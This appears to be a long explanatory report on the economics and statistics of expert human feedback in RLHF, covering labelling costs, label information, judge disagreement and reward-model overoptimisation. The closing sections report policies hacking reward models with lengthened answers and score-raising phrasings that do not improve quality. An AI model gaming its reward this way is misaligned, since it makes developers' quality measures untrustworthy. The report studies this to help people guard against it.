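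Judging time need not grow in proportion to the task if people judge only part of it. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time to understand what was happening in even a very short clip, and that for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. They therefore used the shortest clips for which people no longer spent most of their judging time getting oriented. A developer could similarly ask experts to judge one section of a report or one stage of an agent's work. This would fail where the quality of the whole depends on how the parts fit together, as in a financial model where an assumption on the first sheet invalidates the last.

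Long agent tasks may also be harder to review than GDPval's finished files. A reviewer has to read the log as well as the final report to find out whether the agent deleted the wrong records or misled a customer.

### The market for expert judgement in 2026

AI developers now buy much of this work through specialised companies. Mercor is among the largest, and its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake and Micro1. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook estimates that the market is worth at least $17 billion, according to Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (February 2026).

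The most reliable revenue figures come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

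Contractors receive a large but uncertain share of this revenue. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report, cites Mercor's website for payments to experts of more than $4 million a day and puts the company's gross revenue in June at an annual rate of more than $2 billion. Those payments come to about $1.5 billion over a full year, or $1 billion if Mercor pays only on working days, which is between half and three-quarters of gross revenue. This estimate is rough because Mercor is growing quickly and the two figures may describe different months.

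Reports of how many contractors Mercor has differ because they count different groups. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that its network has more than 100,000 experts, according to Dagens PS. The company says about 30,000 of them work in a given week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic newspaper report, cites The New York Times for a similar figure of about 30,000 contractors.

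Pay varies widely, and the highest advertised rates, which attract the most attention, are far above the average. Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Al Bayan lists $350 for a psychiatrist, $300–500 for management consultants and investment bankers, and up to $1,000 for venture capital partners. Estimates of Mercor's average pay range from $105 to about $125 an hour, and general tasks such as checking AI search results pay around $50. AI trainers across the industry earn an average of $31 an hour, according to figures Mercor compiled from job sites. Some people who label data in Swedish reported earning as little as €3 an hour, according to Dagens PS, which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

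Some of this spending pays for work other than comparison labels. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions that users might ask, composed an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. The ideal answers are demonstrations, and the lists are rubrics that a person or a model can later use to score other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. On her next project, Katya rated existing conversations on points such as tone, which is closer to classic RLHF.

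Other contractors write clinical cases or mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. Developers can use the results for training or evaluation. The revenue figures don't separate these uses, so nobody can use them to calculate how many comparison labels developers bought.

They do give an upper limit, however. At $105 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 38,000 hours. If everyone at Mercor only judged rollouts, at two hours each, they would judge about 19,000 a day. The 10 million rollouts in the invented example would take almost a year and a half, and the 50,000 labels would take less than three days. Even in a market this large, long tasks need a reward model or another way to spread a small number of judgements over many rollouts.

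### Money, people and turnaround time

Ten million dollars is a small expense for a company that trains leading AI models. It would be 1% of a hypothetical $1 billion computing budget. Makers of foundation models paid Mercor alone more than $500 million in six months. On this view, developers can simply pay for expensive judgement.

That is probably right for a single set of 50,000 two-hour labels. The cost rises if a developer needs many sets, for different fields or for successive versions of the policy, and twenty sets would cost $200 million. It also rises with the length of the task. GDPval's experts needed 27% as long to judge a piece of work as to produce one. At that ratio, reviewing a 100-hour task, the longest in the 220-task subset, would take 27 hours, and 50,000 reviews would cost $135 million. But the ratio is an average over much shorter tasks and may not hold for one that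 long. Developers can also use methods that need fewer labels, and the richest developers could still pay these sums if the results were valuable enough.

Finding the right people may be harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 specialists in a medical field are qualified and willing to judge a model's work for five hours a week. They can produce 500 two-hour labels a week, so a set of 10,000 takes 20 weeks. At $400 an hour, the whole set costs only $8 million. Offering $800 an hour would help only to the extent that it persuaded more specialists to take part or the same ones to give up more clinic time and evenings.

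The evidence for a shortage of experts is mixed. Foody told Fast Company that demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, as the head of a company that sells expert labour, but the high rates for some specialists also suggest a shortage. But Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, and people with doctorates complain online that they cannot get contracts. Both can be true if developers lack experts in some fields but have more than enough applicants in others.

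Better models can also make the shortage worse, because experts need to know more to be useful. A speech and language consultant quoted by Al Bayan said that within weeks of her corrections, the model depended less on her expertise. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. He then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and sees an answer within half an hour, Dagens PS reports. His job is to find hard problems rather than to compare answers, but a judge faces a similar difficulty when the policy's work reaches the limit of the judge's knowledge.

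Subjective tasks can also need more people because tastes vary between audiences. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told CNN that what people find funny varies too much from place to place, and that the work needed experts in each region's humour. Mercor would then have to recruit separate judges for each audience.

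Labelling turnaround time matters because the policy changes during training, and the reward model may need fresh labels on the policy's current outputs. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues requested labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times after the start. If labellers fell behind, training paused until they caught up. After the initial batch, the schedule called for three-quarters of the remaining labels by the halfway point. Bai and colleagues updated their models with new human data about once a week.

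A weekly cycle is manageable when a label takes five minutes, because about 100 people working full time could supply 50,000 labels in a week. At two hours per label, the developer would need 2,500 full-time experts, all trained and available in the same week. Mercor could supply that many people, but most of its experts work part time and know only their own field. The experts would also be idle between rounds unless the developer or another client had other work for them.

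Contractors' accounts suggest that clients already handle this by hiring and dropping people at short notice. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. For her next project, she was asked to attend a training call 45 minutes after signing, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. Another contractor told bianet that a client drastically cut the time allowed per task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the project's workforce. She thought the client wanted a worker to be available for every task immediately. A few anonymous accounts cannot show how common this is. But an expert who is tired, or has half the time the task needs, will probably judge less carefully, so the developer may be getting labels faster at the expense of quality.

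Hiring more people shortens the wait for labels only up to a point. A developer can send 50,000 reviews to 50,000 experts at once, but if each review takes 27 hours of concentrated work, the first label still arrives after more than three working days. In the meantime, the developer must either pause training or keep updating the policy, whose outputs will then differ from those under review.

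## How much does one judgement tell the reward model?

An expert may spend two hours comparing two tax plans, but the reward model receives only "A" or "B". That label carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries the whole bit only if the judge is always right. Suppose each plan is equally likely to be better, and judges pick the better one 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a score gap of 1. Each label then carries 0.16 bits about which plan is better. At 95% accuracy, it would carry 0.71 bits.

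A demonstration specifies every word. The imitation loss measures how much information the text adds to what the model already expected, in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A hypothetical 300-token answer that averages 2 bits per token carries 600 bits. In GDPval, a demonstration cost about as much as four judgements, and four comparison labels carry at most four bits.

Most of those 600 bits have little to do with quality, though. They reflect choices such as whether the expert wrote "begin" or "start" and which of several good examples they used. A comparison label concerns only which output the judge thought was better, and it applies to text that a model wrote, but it leaves out the judge's reason. A judge who rejects plan B over one wrong tax rate produces the same label as a judge who dislikes B's tone.

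### Close pairs and hidden differences

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the gap between the two answers' scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces this with

log-odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ = η + βΔ.

Δ is the true quality gap, or how much better y₁ would seem to a judge who had considered everything relevant. β represents attention and sets how strongly Δ affects the choice. η is a default preference that doesn't depend on quality, such as a lean towards the longer answer or the one on the left.

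The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. β is high when the evidence is easy to gather. Xing presents the formula as a simplification motivated by the theory and does not claim to have derived it from labellers' behaviour.

Judges can split almost evenly over a pair of answers because the two are about equally good, or because the judges miss a large difference between them. The values in this table are invented, and the default is zero.

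| Pair | True gap Δ | Attention β | Log-odds | Labels for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical recipes | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Two answers about a medicine, one with a wrong dose that few judges notice | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| The same two answers, when judges check the dose | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

Bradley-Terry training would learn the same score gap, about 0.2, from the first and second rows. That gap is right for the recipes, but for the medicine it means a dangerous error hardly lowers the score, so training does little to steer the policy away from it.

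A default preference can make most labels favour the worse answer. Suppose the answer with the correct dose is shorter, and judges' preference for length shifts the log-odds of choosing it by −0.5. If few judges notice the error in the other answer, the log-odds become −0.3 and only 43% of labels favour the better answer. Collecting more labels would then make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. If judges checked the dose, 82% of labels would favour the better answer despite the preference for length. A good fit to the data would not reveal the problem, because a reward model can represent a consistent preference for length as part of the score.

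### Why inattention is so expensive

Xing calculates the Fisher information in one label, a standard measure of how precisely data pin down an unknown number. For the gap Δ, with β and η known, it is

β² · q(1 − q),

where q is the chance of choosing y₁. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, a label's information is at most β²/4. Halving the attention cuts this limit to a quarter, and dividing the attention by ten cuts it to a hundredth. If the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1, a label carries 0.16 bits about which it is at β = 1, but only 0.0018 bits at β = 0.1. The judge's accuracy falls only from 73% to 52%.

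Suppose a developer wants to know whether the gap is +δ or −δ, and will accept a probability α of getting the answer wrong. Xing proves that the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ tanh(βδ/2)).

For δ = 1 and a 5% error rate, the numerator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. At β = 1, the denominator is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462, so the fraction is about 3.5 and the developer needs at least 4 labels. At β = 0.1, the denominator is 0.1 × tanh(0.05) ≈ 0.0050, so the fraction is about 324.3 and the developer needs at least 325 labels. No method can achieve this error rate with fewer labels than these minimums, and a simple majority vote would need 11 at β = 1 and about 1,100 at β = 0.1.

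At GDPval's estimated $86 per judgement, 325 labels on one pair would cost about $28,000. Developers seldom label a pair that often, because a reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs. But Xing also proves a more general bound. However the pairs are chosen, the total information in the labels limits what the learner can recover, no matter how many labels there are. Roughly, 1,000 labels at β = 0.1 provide as much information as 10 at β = 1.

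If a developer halves the time allowed per judgement, the same budget buys twice as many labels. But by the same rule, if judges' attention falls by more than about 30%, the faster labels contain less information in total than the slower ones would have.

It also complicates the choice of which pairs to label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative when the outcome is closest to 50–50, so developers may look for such pairs. But at β = 0 with no default, the outcome is also exactly 50–50, and the labels contain no information about quality.

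### How three correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

So far the reward model has learned gaps of the wrong size. In Xing's example, which has no default, it also learns the wrong order, even though the majority judges every pair correctly.

Three invented tax plans illustrate Xing's numbers. Their true qualities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C share a layout, so C's mistakes stand out when the two are side by side. A has a different layout, which makes it harder to compare with either. Developers collect the same number of labels on each pair and fit one score per plan.

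| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Labels for the better plan | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The labels imply that A is 0.4 above B and that B is 2.0 above C. A should therefore be 2.4 above C, but the labels on that pair put it only 0.4 above. No three scores can match all three gaps, so the fitted scores are a compromise of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beat C by a wider margin, even though most people who compared A and B chose A.

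More labels with the same levels of attention would make the result more precise without correcting it. DPO is open to the same error, since it also assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. Xing shows that a larger reward model would not solve the problem, because different combinations of quality, attention and default predict exactly the same choices. Distinguishing between them requires something besides the choices, such as a measurement of how carefully people looked or a protocol that makes them look harder.

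### Chatbot votes and tilted bars

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two language models. The public dataset has 57,477 contests between 64 models. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and keeping only the largest connected group, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

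If one score per model explained the votes, the gaps would add up around every loop of models, apart from random noise. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds failed to add up. In 2,000 simulations of votes from the best-fitting scores, noise alone produced 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of runs. One score per model therefore does not fully explain these votes.

The best scores come close, however, losing about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise. The result also weakens when Xing counts ties as half a win for each side, and it loses statistical significance in one version of that analysis. Inattention is only one possible cause. The votes combine different people and prompts, so a model that is better at code and worse at poetry could produce the same pattern.

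This test would not detect voters who pay equally little attention to every pair, because that shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. The small misfit is therefore not evidence that voters notice hidden errors.

The other case study uses an existing experiment on visual perception, in which the true gap is known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their attention in Xing's sense, which here includes effort and eyesight, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. By the β² rule, a label on a close pair from the most sensitive participant carried about 36 times as much information as one from the least sensitive.

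A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with about the same shift in the log-odds as one full step in quality, though people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

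Xing concludes that response times could separate a near-tie from a large gap that judges fail to resolve. The experiment supports only part of that claim, because its judges could see the difference between the two bars, and a larger visible difference speeds up the choice. A judge who never notices a wrong dose in an answer has no reason to decide faster or slower because of it.

### Do judges disagree through error or through values?

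Nobody can measure β directly in RLHF, but agreement between judges gives a rough idea of how noisy the labels are. Two judges choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. In the InstructGPT work, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

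Suppose every pair has a right answer and judges make independent errors at the same rate. Then 73% agreement means each judge is right about 84% of the time and each label carries about 0.36 bits. At 63% agreement, the figures are 75% and 0.20 bits.

More recent agreement figures are no better. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to agreeing about 73% of the time if they chose each side equally often.

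People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. Participants could also rate two answers "about the same", so some changes were probably not full reversals.

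*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in two public datasets, and counts a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Such differences were routine for the typical annotator. But similar prompts can deserve different scores, so this is weaker evidence of error than inconsistent answers to a repeated question would be.

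If people's own answers vary this much, a good part of the disagreement between people may be noise too. But some of it reflects what they value, as a study of psychiatrists shows. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language-model replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. They first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing where their ratings differed.

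The psychiatrists still agreed poorly on every scale. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than differences between raters or error, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies related to ADHD.

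Agreement was lowest on how well a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that high marks went only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it enough that a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. They disagreed about what an AI should say to a person in distress, and neither had misread the scale or overlooked something in the reply.

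Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are. Each rated every reply only once, so the study cannot measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. They also gave ratings, whereas RLHF usually uses comparisons. A psychiatrist who rates every reply low can still agree with a lenient colleague about which of two replies is better. But these three would probably disagree about many comparisons too, because one put avoiding harm first, another asked whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and the third asked whether it suited the person's culture.

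Errors and differences in values call for different remedies. Independent errors cancel out as labels accumulate, and more time or better tools can reduce them. But averaging the ratings of people whose values differ can produce a view that none of them holds. If one psychiatrist wants an explicit reminder and another finds it cold, training on the average could produce a half-hearted reminder that neither would have written. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping ratings separate by approach.

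High agreement doesn't prove that judges are right, either. They may agree because they all favour the longer answer or all missed the same error. Asking judges for their reasons and giving them more time help to show why they agree or disagree. Judges who change their minds once somebody points out the wrong dose had overlooked it, whereas the psychiatrists would presumably have stood by their ratings.

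### What judges can add in the same time

A judge who has read two long answers carefully knows much more than which one is better, and can record some of this in little extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked, tick the reasons from a list, and then choose the better answer with a short explanation. This took 455 seconds per pair on average, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. The annotators marked about five passages in each answer and gave almost four reasons per passage.

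The researchers then had the small language model that wrote the answers revise each disliked passage in turn. Each revision produced a new training pair, with the revised text preferred to the version before it. When people compared the models' answers, a model trained on these pairs scored 1,634 on the Elo scale, while a model trained on ordinary choices scored 1,465. On the usual reading of that scale, people would prefer the first model's answers about 73% of the time.

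The gain is promising but uncertain, since it rests on 263 human comparisons and a model with 8 billion parameters. The model trained on revisions, unlike the other, had also first learned to imitate the fully revised answers, though that step alone brought no improvement over the original model. Each revision also doesn't add an independent human judgement, because the model wrote the new wording itself and nobody checked whether every step was an improvement.

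An earlier experiment also found that detailed feedback took little extra time. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), annotators working on long answers needed about six minutes per sample, whether they gave detailed feedback or an overall preference. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that labelling every step or token by hand takes too much labour for the amounts of data in modern training. Both claims can be true, because marking a few passages is quick once an annotator has spent minutes reading the text, while labelling every step of a long solution means checking every step.

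Written critiques could provide still more information. "The dose in the third paragraph is ten times too high" identifies the error, its location and the correction, which no number of A-or-B labels on that pair would do. But a model has to interpret the comment before the comment can affect training. CH-Wang and colleagues allowed written comments alongside the tick boxes but did not test their effect separately.

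Developers can also split one broad question into narrower ones. If one reply is more helpful and another is safer, a single overall choice does not show which consideration decided it. Touvron and colleagues gave Llama 2's annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and collected an extra safety label when safety was the subject. But more ratings do not always provide proportionally more information. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the second score added little to the first.

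Rankings can also extract more from each reading. A ranking of four outputs carries at most 4.6 bits and a ranking of nine at most 18.5, compared with one bit for a pair. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than 36 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from the others. *Beyond Labels* (2026) chooses between types of question by the information they should yield per unit of human time. Its timing data on images suggest that the time needed to rank a set grows roughly in proportion to its size. If that held exactly, ranking nine outputs would take 4.5 times as long as comparing two and could yield up to 18 times as much information. The pattern may not hold for long text, because nine tax plans are much harder to keep in mind than nine pictures.

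Response times require no extra work from the judge. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers a choice. The evidence builds up faster when the gap between the two options is larger. In their version, when the gap grows from 2 to 3, the chance of choosing the better option rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the average decision time falls by 31%. Response times are therefore most useful when preferences are strong and choices are predictable. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and reports faster learning in simulations based on three real datasets.

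Response times could also show how strongly different groups feel. Suppose three people slightly prefer answer A, by 0.5 each, and two strongly prefer B, by 2 each. A wins the vote, but the average preference favours B by 0.5. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover such an average from choices and response times without knowing who gave which label.

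The evidence from real language-model labels is less encouraging. Sawarni and colleagues simulated the response times in their experiments. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used response times recorded from 227 crowdworkers in the MultiPref dataset and found that the times did not help. The workers also filled in ratings and explanations, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength of preference. If so, asking for richer feedback can spoil the timing data.

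Kaufmann and colleagues did better by treating a preference as stronger when more of the four annotators shared it. This raised the reward model's score on a standard test by 3 percentage points and let the model match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, each pair needed four annotations, so a developer who normally collects one label per pair would need nearly three times as many labels to use 30% fewer pairs.

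## Does the model keep improving with more judgements and more training?

Once a developer has spent its labelling budget and fitted a reward model to the labels, it can keep training the policy against that model for as long as it has computing power. The policy's score will rise, but the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. With enough training, the policy will produce some answers that are better and others that score well only because the estimate is wrong.

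### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes during this search. Using people would have required a huge number of judgements at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, as the judge. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the judge labelled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a smaller model's score and tracked the judge's score, which they treated as the true reward.

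The experiments used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. A larger n means stronger optimisation for the reward model's score. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the starting model's ordinary answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

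Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the true reward of the starting model to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The researchers fitted both to the data separately for each method.

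The table works through the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at best-of-147. At best-of-22,000, the developer generates 150 times as many answers as at the peak, but the chosen ones are no better than with best-of-6. The developer couldn't detect this decline from the reward model's score, which keeps rising.

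With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve peaks much later, at d ≈ 20. The real coefficients differ between the methods, so the size of this gap is not meaningful, but its direction matches the experiments, in which reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did, both to improve and to overoptimise. A developer therefore cannot reuse one method's safe KL limit for the other.

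Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has a known flaw near the start, where it implies infinitely fast improvement.

Random errors in the reward model cannot explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, because half of the excess is random error. Optimising such a score improves true quality by half as much as it raises the score, but it never makes the answers worse.

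Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Perhaps the longer answer was always the better one in the labelled pairs, so the reward model learned to favour length. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers, well beyond what anyone wants to read. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

These experiments don't capture mistakes in human judgement, because the simulated judge's labels were right by definition. People can choose answers that only appear to be what they want, so a policy trained on their labels could overoptimise against the people as well as against the reward model.

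### What larger reward models and more labels change

As reward models grew larger, β shrank smoothly, so the true reward peaked higher and at a larger d. In the invented example, halving β to 0.125 would double the highest true reward to 2 and move the peak to d = 4. Best-of-n would need 24 million answers per prompt to reach that peak, so in practice a developer using it with that reward model would run out of computing power before overoptimising.

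More labels also raised the peak and reduced the decline after it, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same labels four times did not help, while using four times as many different labels helped substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of label count.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak quality at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less because it started out better. It did not exploit the reward model any faster than the smaller one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

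At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same true reward. The penalty only made the policy converge sooner, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds in general, the penalty can keep the true reward from falling after its peak, but raising the peak requires better labels or a better reward model.

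*Direct Preference Optimization* removed the separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also improve and then get worse as the policy moves away from the starting model. The study measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the study is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

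The missing formula for label count arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparison labels and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If K is too small, the policy leaves improvements unused. If it is much larger than log M, the extra freedom mostly lets the policy exploit errors.

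If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so each further improvement takes many more answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the simplified theory, the labels give no information about any other answer, so the learner can do no better than find the best of those 2M. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, but the theory represents this only crudely.

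If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 labels to a million would increase it by just 22%. Another tenfold increase, to 10 million, would add 8%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as learners. They varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward at each amount. For the smallest learner, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for growth in proportion to √M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, but the proposed formula fit the larger learners better. Under both formulas, returns diminish steeply. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

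These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and never trained a policy. The researchers also chose the pairs to be labelled in advance. Both limits matter because developers can instead collect labels as the policy changes and choose which pairs to ask about.

### More prompts, more computing and larger policies

Besides collecting more labels, a developer can run the policy on more prompts, sample more answers to each, or start with a larger policy. None of these requires further human labelling. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu tried all three. They trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, and tested them on mathematics, science questions, programming, general knowledge and chat.

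The reward rose steadily throughout training, which drew on a pool of more than 200,000 prompts. Scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then hardly moved. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one usually helped, but going up to 16 added little, and on the chat test it made the policy clearly worse.

The gains were modest even with the best settings. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training with four answers per prompt and a reward model of the same size raised this to 52.3. With 16 answers and a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average reached 53.6.

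Larger policies gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. A larger policy starts with fewer mistakes, so it has less room to improve. The reward model may also be worse at telling a strong policy's answers apart, which would be a more serious limit, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

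Both the reward model and the policy's training limited improvement. When Hou and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, the picked answers improved far more than the trained policy did. The reward model could therefore identify better answers that the policy had not learned to write reliably, and a better training algorithm might have achieved more of that improvement.

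The extra prompts came without new labels and only made the policy train longer against the same reward model, so these results do not rule out gains from more human judgement. The reward model kept improving with more data on mathematics problems, and new problems helped more than further solutions to old ones. The tests mostly measured correctness, and the reward model had learned partly from right-or-wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks that only people can judge.

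Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance looked for the cause of the plateau in a larger experiment, reported in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million, but performance did not improve. It peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The reward model rated the policy's answer higher than the reference answer for about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read the policy's answers, they found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned phrasings that raised the score without improving the answer, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

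Shen and colleagues also found that the policy's answers became steadily more alike. That slows learning, because the update depends on differences in score between answers, and similar answers tend to score about the same.

To fix this, they kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy scored lowest, since those were harder to hack, and began training with mathematics and programming tasks. Human ratings of the larger of two models, which had about 150 billion parameters, rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%.

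How long scores kept improving also depended on the type of reward. On tasks with an automatic check, scores improved for the whole run. Where the reward model could compare an answer with a known solution, they improved until about step 2,800. Where it had no known solution, on the tasks that depend most on judgement, they improved only until about step 2,100.

### Why old labels go stale

In all of these experiments, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed. For the career prompt from the start, the first labels trained the reward model to score concrete steps above five versions of "stay positive". After some policy training, every answer contains concrete steps, and the useful comparison is between two good plans. The reward model still scores each plan, but it may never have been trained on a label for a pair like that.

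*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, describes this as a loss of calibration at high rewards. The starting model seldom writes excellent answers, so a reward model trained on its outputs has few examples to guide its scores once the policy improves. The policy also shifts toward unfamiliar outputs because the reward model scores them highly, so the reward model's errors on those outputs do the most harm.

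Fresh labels correct the reward model's errors that the policy has begun to exploit. If the policy has started writing 900-word answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher, people can compare those with 400-word answers and choose the shorter ones. Nobody would have thought to ask for these labels at the start, when the policy never wrote answers that long.

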